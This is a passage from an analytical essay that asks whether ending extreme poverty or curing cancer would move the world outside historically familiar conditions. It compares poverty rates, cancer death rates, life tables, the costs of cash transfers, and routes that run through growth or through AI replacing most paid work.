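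The scores in the table use a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster published in 2011. It classifies each person as deprived or not in each respect, then counts as poor everyone with at least a chosen number of deprivations. The score is the share of people who count as poor multiplied by the average share of possible deprivations they have. If one deprivation is enough, the score is 0.3 × 1 for the first society and 0.9 × ⅓ for the second, so both score 0.3. With that cut-off, the score is the average of the three separate rates, so it doesn't depend on whether the deprivations affect the same people. With a cut-off of two, the first society scores 0.3 and the second scores 0, which is the largest difference possible at these rates.

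The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which uses this method, sets the cut-off at a third of the weighted deprivations. The method needs all the answers to come from the same person or household, so separate surveys of income, health and schooling won't work, however good each one is.

The economists Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon showed in 1982 that which of the two societies is better depends on how the good things in life interact. Suppose there are two people but only one portion of health and one portion of schooling. Either each person gets one good, or one person gets both and the other gets neither. A life with neither good is worth 0, and a life with both is worth 10. If a life with one good is worth 8, sharing gives a total of 16 and concentrating gives 10. If a life with one good is worth only 2, because ill people can't make much use of schooling, sharing gives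 4 and concentrating still gives 10.

Two value models could encode these opposite views and still agree in their ratings of people who have both goods and of people who have neither. The disagreement stays hidden while the two goods occur together, as income and life expectancy tend to across countries. An AI could reveal it by changing who has which good, even if the total of each good stayed the same.

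The same problem arises over time. A poverty rate of 10 per cent every year could mean that one person in ten is poor for life, or that everyone is poor for a tenth of their life. Yearly records, however detailed, can't show which is true unless each person's records are linked across years. Comparing world states by whole lives can therefore give a different result from comparing them by single years.

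### Whether people judge lives or societies

For Steiner's purpose, the best unit is the one that people's judgements are about, and there is a good case that this is the individual life. Most of what people know about good and bad conditions comes from living in them or watching others do so. Millions of people have been poor and then comfortable and can compare the two, but nobody can compare two whole worlds this way. Many moral theories, including utilitarianism, also hold that a society is good or bad only because of how its members' lives go. If these theories are right and people can judge every life in a new world, the world's lack of precedent matters much less.

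The distribution of welfare still matters somewhat, because people who agree about how good each life is may disagree about how to combine them. One person may give everyone's welfare equal weight, while another gives extra weight to the worst off. They would agree about any change that makes everyone better off, but could disagree sharply about a society where one person has 91 units of welfare and nine have 1 each.

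People also care about things that aren't part of any one life. Many would object to the world of identical librarians, though no librarian has anything to complain about. Many would also object if one company gained control of every army, even if it never used them and daily life went on as before. Equality and self-government are also properties of groups. Someone who checked only whether individual lives were familiar could miss all of these.

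People's lives also depend on the people around them. Literacy gets a person a better job when few others can read than when everyone can, and the economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that people's satisfaction with their income depends partly on what others earn. A literate person's life in a fully literate world may therefore differ from the precedents that seem to match it.

One could deal with this by adding facts about the surroundings to each person's list of features, but the result depends heavily on which facts are added. Including the share of the world's adults who can read would make every life in the fully literate world unprecedented, so comparing people would be no different from comparing worlds. The literacy rate in the person's own town would avoid this problem, since many people have already lived in towns where almost everyone could read.

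A person together with the surroundings they deal with seems the best default unit. It keeps most of the billions of records and includes the neighbours, colleagues and local officials who affect how a life goes. A few facts about the whole society, above all who holds power, still need a separate comparison, because a villager might notice nothing on the day one company took control of every army.

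## Whether curing cancer counts as unfamiliar

Whether a world without cancer would be familiar depends partly on what counts as a cure. People could stop getting the disease, or they could still get it but stop dying of it. Even if nobody died of cancer, some patients could still die early of heart damage from the treatment, so a stricter goal is for patients to live as long as people who never had cancer. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, asks for no cancer deaths, no illness from cancer and no new cancers in survivors.

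A region can be far from one of these goals, a world with no new cancer cases, but closer than average to another, a world with no cancer deaths. Sung, Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Global cancer statistics 2024*, estimate that 20.6 million people developed cancer in 2024 and 9.8 million died of it. Australia and New Zealand have the highest rate of new cases of any region, at 477 per 100,000 men and 396 per 100,000 women, but their death rates are slightly below the world average.

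### The cancer death rate

Older populations have more cancer, so researchers compare age-standardized rates, which are the rates populations would have if they all had the same mix of ages. By this measure, cancer killed 106.2 of every 100,000 men and 72.8 of every 100,000 women worldwide in 2024. No country or region has a rate of zero, so a world without cancer deaths has single-variable novelty. How far outside the record that world lies depends on which record one uses. The last column of the table divides the gap between zero and the lowest recorded rate by the width of the recorded range, as the tool by Mesgaran and colleagues does.

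| Record | Lowest rate per 100,000 | Highest | Zero's distance, in range widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 countries in 2022, ages 30 to 69 | 48.3 | 264.5 | 0.22 |
| World regions in 2024, men | 68.7 | 157.5 | 0.77 |
| World regions in 2024, women | 58.6 | 108.0 | 1.19 |
| Spain, 1980 to 2024, men | 239 | 363 | 1.9 |
| Spain, 1980 to 2024, women | 126 | 182 | 2.3 |
| The whole world, 1990 to 2024 | about 114 | about 150 | about 3.2 |

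The country figures come from *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025), and the Spanish figures from *Changes in life expectancy due to trends in cancer mortality rates* (Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues, 2026). The last row combines a fall of 23.9 per cent between 1990 and 2023 with a forecast for 2024, both from *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025). These studies use different standard populations, so rows can be compared only by the last column. By that measure, a rate of zero is about fourteen times as far from the world's recent past as from the rates countries have recorded.

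The evidence for the shortest distance is weak because that distance depends on Sierra Leone's cancer death rate, the lowest of any country. According to UICC, an international federation of cancer organisations, only one country in four reports reliable data on deaths. If many cancer deaths in Sierra Leone go unrecorded and the true lowest national rate is nearer 95, the average for Central America, the distance rises from 0.22 to 0.56.

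The cancer death rate is unlikely to get much closer to zero on present trends. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* forecasts a further fall of only 5.6 per cent by 2050. It also finds a higher death rate in high-income countries (124.1) than in lower-middle-income ones (94.2), even after adjusting for age, so a value model might link cancer deaths with good conditions for reasons besides longer lives.

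### Cancers that are nearly cured

A few cancers are already close to one of the goals. Testicular cancer, for example, is close to the goal of no deaths. Worldwide, it kills about 0.2 men per 100,000 each year, and there are only 13 deaths for every 100 new cases, compared with 92 for pancreatic cancer. However, 71,000 men a year still develop testicular cancer.

In rich countries, about nine in ten children with the most common childhood leukaemia live for at least five years after diagnosis. In the early 1960s, hardly any did. But the treatment later causes heart disease or a second cancer in some of them, so they don't yet live as long as other people and don't meet Gandjour's definition of a cure.

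The World Health Organization defines elimination of cervical cancer as fewer than 4 new cases per 100,000 women a year, so some women could still get the disease after it is eliminated. The world rate is 12.4, but a few countries are already below 4. Eliminating cervical cancer in this sense would therefore be unprecedented for the world but not for a country.

### Why a cure adds only a few years

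Curing cancer would change other features besides the cancer death rate, such as how long people live. Demographers estimate that change with a cause-deleted life table.

1. For each age group, find the probability p that someone who enters it survives to the next.
2. Replace p with the probability of surviving if nobody died of cancer.
3. Start with 100,000 newborns and apply the new probabilities in turn to find how many are alive at each age.
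4. Add up the years they all live and divide by 100,000 to get the new life expectancy.

The formula for the replacement, as given in *Impact of musculoskeletal disorders on healthy life expectancy in Japan*, is

ln(p without cancer) = (1 − cancer deaths ÷ all deaths) × ln(p).

In the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's life table for Japan in 2025, *令和７(2025)年簡易生命表の概況*, 89,892 of 100,000 newborn boys reach the age of 65 and 84,453 reach 70, so 5,439 die in between and p is 0.9395. Suppose that cancer causes 40 per cent of those deaths. The formula then raises p to 0.9632, and deaths among the same 89,892 men fall to 3,304. Subtracting 40 per cent of the deaths would give 3,263, which leaves out the 41 men who escape cancer but die of something else before they turn 70.

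This substitution of one cause of death for another increases over time. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, calculated that a cure would prevent 350,000 American deaths in its first year and lower the death rate by nearly 18 per cent. If the cure saved 30,000 people in one month, only about 24 of them would die of other causes by the end of that month. But over time more people would reach the ages at which heart disease kills, and the number of deaths would rise again. In the long run, American men would gain only 2.265 years, or about 3 per cent, of life expectancy at 1964 death rates.

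Keyfitz explains the small gain with a quantity called H, which is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates at every age fall by 1 per cent. If l(a) is the share of newborns still alive at age a, then

H = −(sum of l(a) × ln l(a) over all ages) ÷ (sum of l(a) over all ages).

If the risk of death were the same at every age, H would be 1, and cutting the risk by 1 per cent would lengthen life by 1 per cent. If everyone died at exactly 75, H would be 0. American men in 1964 had an H of about 0.20, because most deaths already came late in life and at similar ages. Cancer accounted for 0.03 of this, so preventing 1 per cent of cancer deaths would lengthen life by 0.03 per cent. Eliminating tuberculosis had lengthened life more, because the disease killed people who might otherwise have lived for decades.

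Keyfitz regards these estimates as upper limits. The calculation assumes that people saved from cancer are as healthy as others of their age, but many would probably be more prone to heart disease and other illnesses.

### Comparison with the longest-lived countries

Recent estimates are slightly higher than Keyfitz's. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, removing cancer would add 3.07 years for Japanese men and 2.66 for women. According to the Taipei Times (2024), Taiwan's official figure for 2023 is 3.46 years, and Gandjour estimates 3.25 for Germany. The table adds the Japanese and German gains to current life expectancies. The German results are rough because Gandjour used 2014 data and gives one figure for both sexes.

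| Population | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2022 to 2024 | 78.5 | 83.2 |
| Germany without cancer | about 81.7 | about 86.4 |
| Japan, 2025 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Japan without cancer | 84.4 | 90.0 |
| Hong Kong, 2025 | 83.3 | 88.7 |

Hong Kong has the highest life expectancies in the ministry's international comparison. Without cancer, Germany's would still be lower than Hong Kong's, and Japan's would be a little over a year higher. That difference is about 4 per cent of the range between Hong Kong and the lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Countries have also been through larger changes. Llorca and colleagues report that Spanish men gained 9.0 years of life expectancy between 1980 and 2024, and that falling cancer death rates contributed only 0.62 years of that gain.

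The total death rate leads to a similar conclusion. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* puts the world's age-standardized rate at 701.5 per 100,000 in 2023 and Singapore's at 301.3. Without cancer, the world's rate would be roughly 587, still almost twice Singapore's.

Age structure would also stay within the recorded range, at least at first. If the number of births and the death rates stayed constant, I calculate from the ministry's figures that about 24 per cent of Japan's population would eventually be 65 or older at 2025 death rates, and about 26 per cent if nobody died of cancer. The share is already about 29 per cent today because people have had fewer children. With no cancer deaths and the present birth rate, it would eventually rise above that level.

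### A half-finished cure as a new combination

A partial cure could produce combination novelty. In Sun and colleagues' figures, cancer causes about 8 per cent of deaths at ages 30 to 69 in Western and Middle Africa, compared with 40 to 46 per cent in Australia and New Zealand and in Europe outside the east. The share is higher in the latter regions largely because fewer people there die at those ages from other causes.

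Suppose Australia and New Zealand halved their cancer deaths and nothing else changed. Their cancer death rate at those ages would be about 55 per 100,000, still above Sierra Leone's. Cancer's share of deaths would fall from 45 to 29 per cent, well within the range for world regions. The only rich region with a share that low is Northern America, where more people die early of other causes. The combination of such long lives and such a low cancer share would therefore be new for a region, even though each feature alone would pass a range check.

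Combining the best results for different cancers could have the same effect. Lung cancer is rare in Western Africa, but breast cancer kills 20 to 25 women per 100,000 there. In Eastern Asia, breast cancer kills 6 to 10 women per 100,000, but lung cancer is common. If a country had Western Africa's lung cancer rate and Eastern Asia's breast cancer death rate, each rate would have a precedent, but the combination might not.

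### One life, a circle of people and a population

Living without cancer is normal for an individual, since only about one person in five ever develops it. The chance that a whole group avoids cancer falls quickly as the group grows. If everyone's risk were one in five and cases were independent, the chance that nobody in a household of four ever developed cancer would be 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. For a circle of 20 people it would be about 1 per cent, and for 100 people about two in ten billion.

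This matters for the unit the last section favoured, a person together with the people around them. Tens of millions of people may have a circle of 20 in which nobody ever gets cancer. With circles of 100, there might be one or two such people in the world, or somewhat more in practice because cancer runs in families. A lifetime without cancer is therefore familiar for a single person but unfamiliar for a person together with everyone they know.

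### Vaccines, drugs and rewritten cells

Familiar methods alone could bring the world's cancer death rates below those of any region today. Sung and colleagues cite an estimate that 48 per cent of cancer deaths are potentially avoidable, 33 per cent through prevention, such as less smoking and vaccination against cancer-causing viruses, and 15 per cent through earlier detection and better access to treatment. If death rates fell by 48 per cent for both sexes, they would be about 55 per 100,000 men and 38 per 100,000 women.

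A cure made up of familiar drugs could also change the economy in unfamiliar ways. Gandjour imagines a cure that arrives as a series of ordinary new cancer drugs, each priced at the usual rate per added year of life. Germany's total health spending would more than triple. Even allowing for cheaper copies once patents expire, the share of income that goes to public health insurance would rise from 15.7 to 37 per cent. Excluding the cost of the drugs, lifetime health spending would rise by only about €10,000 per person, because savings on cancer care would nearly pay for the extra years of life. The price of the drugs therefore largely determines whether health spending in the end state is familiar.

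In 2004, Aubrey de Grey and colleagues proposed a cancer treatment without precedent. The protective caps on chromosomes shorten each time a cell divides, and most cancers can keep growing only because their cells rebuild these caps. Doctors would delete the genes needed for this from as many of a patient's cells as possible. Healthy stem cells need those genes too, so doctors would have to replace the stem cells in the blood, gut, skin and other tissues about once every ten years.

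Nobody has ever treated a person this way. If it worked, the cancer death rate could be the same as with drugs, but everyone would die if the clinics stayed closed for long enough. People with type 1 diabetes already depend on ongoing treatment to stay alive, but no whole population does.

AI has so far contributed mainly to familiar methods. Hospitals use it to read scans and to outline tumours before radiotherapy, and drug companies use it to design molecules. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than ordinary screening and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Such tools could speed up a familiar kind of progress. If an AI designed its own cure, the method might be more like de Grey's.

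The cancer death rate alone seems a poor measure for Steiner's purpose, because people are more likely to disagree about the cure's other consequences, such as its cost, an older population or dependence on clinics, than about the fall in deaths.

| Features compared | Verdict | Deciding number |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer death rate, against countries | Unfamiliar | Zero, against a lowest recorded rate of 48.3 at ages 30 to 69 |
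| Cancer death rate, against the world's own past | Much more unfamiliar | Zero is about 3.2 range widths below the record |
| New cases of cervical cancer, by the WHO's threshold | Familiar for a country, unfamiliar for the world | A threshold of 4, against a world rate of 12.4 |
| Total death rate of the world | Familiar | About 587, against Singapore's 301 |
| Life expectancy in Germany | Familiar | About 1.6 years below Hong Kong's for men and 2.3 for women |
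| Life expectancy in Japan | Slightly unfamiliar | Just over a year above Hong Kong's |
| Share of people aged 65 or older, with constant births | Familiar | About 26%, against 29% in Japan now |
| Long lives and cancer's share of deaths, after half a cure | New combination for a region | 29%, against 40 to 46% in comparable regions |
| One person's life | Familiar | About four people in five never develop cancer |
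| A person and 100 people around them | Almost without precedent | About two chances in ten billion |
| Known prevention and treatment | Familiar method, but an unfamiliar result for a region | 48% of deaths potentially avoidable |
| Drugs at current German prices | Familiar method, but unfamiliar spending | 37% of income, against 15.7% |
| Deleting genes throughout the body | Unfamiliar | No patients so far |

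## Whether ending poverty counts as unfamiliar

Many countries have almost no extreme poverty, whereas no country has ever been free of cancer deaths. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, a line that replaced the earlier one of $2.15 in June 2025 (World Bank, *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines*, 2025). These are international dollars, each of which buys about what a dollar buys in the United States.

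The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1 per cent of the world's population, were extremely poor by this definition in 2024, and it projects 9.8 per cent for 2026. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) puts the rate at around 60 per cent in 1950, though the early figures depend on few surveys and on strong assumptions about how much the poor gained from economic growth.

### The world's rate and the rates of its regions

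A world extreme poverty rate of zero would be unprecedented, but it isn't very far from the recorded range. Since 1950 the rate has ranged from about 60 per cent to 9.8 per cent, so zero is 0.2 range widths below the lowest recorded rate, by the same measure as for cancer death rates. Starting in 1990 makes the comparison with cancer fairer. The World Bank's *Poverty* page gives 2.3 billion extremely poor people for that year, about 43 per cent of the population. Zero is then 0.3 range widths below the lowest recorded rate, compared with about 3.2 for the world's cancer death rate.

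A poverty rate of zero is even closer to familiar conditions when the comparison is between regions. World Bank figures for 2022, as reported by fundsforNGOs, range from 45.5 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa to 1.1 per cent in Europe and Central Asia and 0.7 per cent in a group of other high-income countries. Zero is below the lowest of these by only 0.02 times the width of that range. Part of the 0.7 per cent may also come from how poverty is measured, since an income survey can record no income for someone living on savings.

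A rule that favoured familiar rates could have the ugly result of favouring a rise in extreme poverty over its end. If countries continue on their current paths, Mahler projects that the world rate will rise to around 15 per cent by 2050, adding more than 600 million poor people. The world already passed through 15 per cent as the rate fell from 60, so by this feature alone the increase would be familiar and an end to extreme poverty would not.

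### Higher lines

The World Bank also reports how many people live on less than $4.20 and $8.30 a day. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts 3.7 billion people, or about 45 per cent of the world, below the $8.30 line. Even if everyone had once been below that line, the recorded range would be only 55 percentage points wide, so zero would be at least 0.8 range widths below that range.

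The World Bank uses $28 a day as a standard of prosperity, and the world doesn't currently consume enough for everyone to reach it. The Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* puts average consumption at $22 a day in 2026. Even if people shared everything equally, consumption would have to rise by at least 27 per cent to bring everyone to $28.

It isn't clear which poverty line people have in mind when they hope for an end to poverty. The World Bank bases its lines on those that countries set for themselves. For an earlier revision, its staff compiled 1,381 national lines from 157 countries. Richer countries tend to set higher lines, as Mahler notes, so the line people have in mind will probably rise as the world gets richer. Measured against a fixed line, poverty could end while most people in that richer world still thought there was plenty of it.

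### Relative poverty

Some poverty lines rise with other people's incomes. The European Union, for example, counts people as at risk of poverty if they have less than 60 per cent of their country's median income. Suppose five households have $10, $20, $30, $40 and $100 a day. The median is $30 and the line is $18, so one household in five is poor. Doubling every income also doubles the line, so one household in five is still poor. Ending poverty in this sense requires changing how incomes are distributed.

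That change needn't help anyone. If a slump halved every income except the lowest, the median would fall to $15 and the poverty line to $9, so the household with $10 would no longer count as poor. A relative poverty rate of zero could therefore occur in a rich society with more equal incomes or in one whose economy had collapsed, and the measure would need other features to tell them apart.

In recent years, rates in the EU have run from about 10 per cent in Czechia to about 22 per cent in Latvia, so zero lies roughly 0.8 range widths below the lowest of these rates. Poverty rates under the two kinds of line can also move in opposite directions. China nearly ended extreme poverty while its inequality rose, so it moved towards one goal and probably away from the other.

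### What ending extreme poverty would cost

The distance in poverty rates doesn't show how much else would have to change. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of doing it with cash. If governments knew exactly how far each household was below the poverty line, paying the difference would cost about 0.08 per cent of world output a year. But household surveys typically reach at most one person in 10,000, so governments don't know who is poor and have to guess from things an official can check, such as what a house is made of.

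The study splits a household survey from each country into two parts. The researchers use the first part, which has 60 per cent of the households, to train a neural network to estimate the likely range of consumption for a household with given characteristics. They then choose the payments that most reduce the poverty gap, which is the total amount by which people fall short of the poverty line. Finally, they apply the payments to the remaining households, whose true consumption they know, and increase the budget until only 1 per cent of people are still poor.

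They minimize the gap instead of the poverty rate because of a problem much like Goodhart's law. Suppose the poverty line is $3 a day, ten people live on $2.90 and one lives on $1. A program designed to reduce the rate with a budget of $1 a day would give 10 cents to each of the ten and nothing to the poorest. With the gap as the target, a payment counts only if the recipient is still below the line, so when incomes are uncertain the money goes first to the households most likely to be poor. In practice, payments designed to shrink the gap also reduced the rate slightly more cheaply than payments designed to reduce the rate itself, because the network's task was easier.

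The latest version, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), covers 34 countries with 76 per cent of the world's extreme poor. Cutting the rate to 1 per cent in each of them would cost $211 billion a year, four times the cost with perfect information. The researchers extend the result to other countries by accounting for how governments overpay more where poor people are rarer and harder to find. The world total comes to $304 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of world output. An October 2025 draft by Sahoo and colleagues, which covered 19 countries, and the version published later that year, which covered 23, both gave 0.3 per cent. The estimate has stayed about the same while the share of the world's poor in the sample rose from 43 to 76 per cent.

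Many larger flows of money already exist. The table's figure for aid comes from the OECD (2026), the figure for remittances from the World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home*, and the figure for military spending from SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks it.

| Yearly flow | Size | Compared with the transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers that cut extreme poverty to 1% | $304 billion | |
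| Foreign aid, 2025 | $174 billion | 0.6 times |
| Money migrants send to low- and middle-income countries, 2024 | $653 billion | 2.1 times |
| Sales of alcoholic drinks, 2024 | $2.4 trillion | 8 times |
| Military spending, 2025 | $2.9 trillion | 9.5 times |

Divided among everyone alive, $304 billion is about 10 cents per person per day. If taxpayers provided the money, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new income distributions would be at most about 20 cents per day, because it includes both the taxpayers' losses and the recipients' gains.

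These figures use the old $2.15 line and a target poverty rate of 1 per cent. The $3.00 line raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64 per cent. If the same increase applied worldwide, the total would be about $500 billion, still less than remittances. The study finds that reaching exactly zero would in effect require paying everyone a basic income, which at $2.15 a day would cost about $1.1 trillion a year in the 34 countries alone. The last percentage point would cost over four times as much as all the progress before it, so if a measure of familiarity includes cost, it shouldn't treat 1 per cent and zero as nearly the same.

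The transfers would also be large for the countries receiving them, at an average of 16 per cent of a recipient country's output, compared with 7 per cent for aid in 2023. Flows that large have precedents, such as remittances to Nepal and Tajikistan, which exceed a quarter of output, but they have reached only some countries at a time. Nobody knows how transfers this large would affect exchange rates and prices if dozens of poor countries received them at once, and the estimate leaves those effects out.

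### Zero poverty at today's income

Ending extreme poverty would also create a new combination of average consumption and poverty rate. In 1990, the world's average consumption was $13 a day and about 43 per cent of people were extremely poor. In 2026, the average is $22 and the rate is 9.8 per cent. The world has never had an average of $22 with a rate of zero.

China's extremely poor population fell from a billion in 1990 to almost none by 2015, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. Its income per person in 2015 was still below the world average. A country with about a sixth of humanity had therefore nearly ended extreme poverty with a lower income per person than the world has now, which seems to me a good country-level precedent.

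Much poorer places are less convincing precedents. The usual example is Kerala, a state in southern India. In the early 1980s its people lived more than ten years longer than the Indian average, and far more of them could read, though their average income was no higher. But in the early 1970s about 60 per cent of them were below India's poverty line, slightly more than in the country as a whole. Kerala shows that people can escape some deprivations, such as short lives and poor schooling, while their incomes remain low. Its government declared the state free of extreme poverty in November 2025, by its own definition, but by then Kerala was considerably richer than the rest of India.

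Simple arithmetic explains why very poor countries provide no precedent. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If nobody is below the poverty line, inequality is greatest when everyone is exactly on the line and one person has all the rest. Therefore

Gini ≤ 1 − (poverty line ÷ average consumption).

A country that averages $3.50 a day per person could end extreme poverty completely only if its Gini were at most 1 − 3 ÷ 3.5, or 0.14. The lowest Gini recorded in any country is around 0.2, so without money from outside, such a country would have to become more equal than any on record. For the world as a whole, which averages $22 a day, the limit is 0.86 and the actual Gini is only about 0.6, so the world could end extreme poverty and remain extremely unequal.

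Even without any such effort, the world is also moving into new combinations of average consumption overall and average consumption among people in extreme poverty. Since 1990, the overall average has risen by about 70 per cent, but the average among people still in extreme poverty has risen by only 10 per cent, to $1.95 a day. The gap between them has nearly doubled, from $11 to $20 a day.

### Cash, growth and AI

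Three countries could reach an extreme poverty rate of zero and still be very different places to live. In the first, foreign donors pay for monthly transfers. The second has growth like China's since 1980, and the third has AI that does most of the work people used to be paid for.

Ending poverty with cash leaves the most unchanged. Reviews cited in the 2026 study find that recipients tend to work and earn slightly more than before, so a family would probably keep its farm or stall and have some extra money. Receiving such payments is also ordinary. The United Nations' *No poverty* page reports that over half the world's population had some form of social protection in 2023. But whole countries would depend on donors, which is unfamiliar. Aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest drop on record, and if donors cut the transfers as abruptly, many families would be poor again within months.

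There is some evidence that people broadly agree about this route. In a survey reported in the 2026 study, 14,150 people in 18 countries gave their views on rich countries contributing 0.5 per cent of their output to poorer ones. Support was 81 per cent if the money went directly to people, and 71 per cent within rich countries. Respondents could state their support without having to pay anything, but the results don't suggest the deep disagreement about values that Steiner worries about.

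Growth has the longest record of any route out of poverty. Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* attributes the decline in poverty from 1960 to 2010 to growth that reached poor people through more jobs, better wages and more productive farms. Households gained their own earning power, which no donor could withdraw, although a recession could still hurt them. But such growth has been hard to repeat in the countries where most poor people now live. The World Bank projects that the world poverty rate would fall to 1.2 per cent by 2050 if every country matched South Korea's historical pace of growth, compared with Mahler's 15 per cent on current paths.

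This kind of growth changes lives a great deal. People leave farms for cities and factories, and their children may live in ways their grandparents would hardly recognize. The change still counts as familiar because many people in other countries have already been through it.

AI could easily provide the money for the $304 billion of transfers, since raising world output by just 1 per cent would produce more than three times that amount. But extra output reaches poor people only if they have something to sell or somebody gives them a share. The World Bank's 2026 poverty report says that nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their ability to work. The employment rate for adults in these households is only 6 percentage points below other people's, so low pay matters more than a lack of jobs. Raising poor workers' earnings towards those of comparable workers could cut poverty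 by nearly half. If AI did most paid work, poor people's labour would lose much of its value, and they could no longer escape poverty through higher wages.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* assesses what AI means for the 5.6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. In *The Global Jobs Challenge*, Chrimes, Kose and Stamm (2026) expect about 1.2 billion young people in developing economies to reach working age between 2025 and 2035. No society has yet supported most of its working-age adults without their labour, so the forecasts for this route rest on the least evidence.

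| | Cash transfers | Growth like China's | AI does most paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What formerly poor people live on | Their own work and a payment | Wages, farms and businesses | Payments or a share of profits |
| Employment | About the same or slightly higher | High | Low |
| What could take the income away | A cut in donors' budgets | A recession | A decision by whoever controls the AI |
| Who owns the means of production | The same people as now | Households, companies and the state | Perhaps a few companies, perhaps everyone |
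| Closest precedent | Today's cash programmes | China and South Korea | Payments from oil wealth |

Oil wealth is a weak precedent. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually about $1,000 to $2,000 in recent years. The extreme poverty line of $3.00 a day comes to $1,095 a year, so the dividend alone roughly matches it. But most adult Alaskans also have jobs. In the Gulf states, oil money pays for much of what citizens receive, but many citizens work for the government and migrants do most of the other work.

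The AI route could also lead to a world that value models rate differently, even if they rate the past alike. During growth like China's, incomes and paid work expanded together, so a model that rates lives by income and one that rates them by useful work would both have counted that growth as an improvement. Their ratings would differ for a country where everyone is comfortable but hardly anyone has a job. Chrimes and colleagues say that jobs provide "income, dignity, and purpose", and AI could supply income without dignity or purpose. Retired people and heirs can live well without paid work, but they live among people who do work.

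Ownership of the AI systems matters too. If everyone owned a share, formerly poor people might be less dependent than they are now, whereas if one company owned the systems, everyone's income could depend on its goodwill. Both arrangements could have the same poverty rate and even the same distribution of income, so a measure that leaves out ownership would treat them as equal.

### Where poverty and cancer come out differently

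Ending extreme poverty is the more familiar goal by most of these choices, mainly because many countries have already nearly done it. Their methods also work at any scale with enough money, whereas nobody has a treatment that cures every cancer.

Poverty also clusters much more than cancer does. More than half of the extreme poor live in nine economies. If extreme poverty were spread randomly, only about one in 30,000 groups of 100 people would include no one in extreme poverty. But billions of people have a social circle of that size with no extreme poverty in it. Cancer is common in every country, so almost no social circle of 100 people is free of it.

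Some ways of ending poverty, however, would take the world further from familiar conditions than curing cancer would. Curing cancer with familiar kinds of drugs would leave most people's work and property as they were, apart from the cost, but ending poverty through AI that replaces most paid work would change both for nearly everyone. An AI that had to stay close to familiar conditions could instead use transfers or ordinary economic growth, because ending extreme poverty doesn't require abundance.

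| Choice | Verdict on ending poverty | Deciding number | Cancer, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| World rate at $3.00, against the world since 1990 | Slightly unfamiliar | Zero is 0.3 range widths below the record | Much more unfamiliar, at 3.2 |
| World rate at $3.00, against regions | Almost familiar | 0.02 range widths | Unfamiliar, at 0.8 to 1.2 |
| World rate at $8.30, against the world's past | Unfamiliar | At least 0.8 range widths | |
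| Nobody below $28 | Impossible at today's consumption | An average of $22 | |
| Relative poverty, against EU countries | Unfamiliar | About 0.8 range widths | |
| Cost to the world of cutting the rate to 1% | Familiar | 0.28% of output, against 2.5% for the military | Unfamiliar spending, at current German drug prices |
| Cost as a share of recipients' output | Familiar only for some countries | 16%, against 7% for aid | |
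| No extreme poverty at the world's average income | New for the world, nearly familiar for a country | China's near-zero rate in 2015 | |
| No extreme poverty at $3.50 a day, without outside money | New combination | A Gini of at most 0.14, against a record low of about 0.2 | |
| One person's life | Familiar | About nine people in ten are above $3.00 | Familiar |
| A person and 100 people around them | Familiar | Billions of such circles | Almost without precedent |
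| Cash transfers | Familiar method on a new scale | 1.7 times current aid | |
| Growth like China's | Familiar for a country | A billion people since 1990 | Known treatments are also familiar |
| AI that replaces most paid work | Unfamiliar | No society so far | Deleting genes throughout the body is also unfamiliar |
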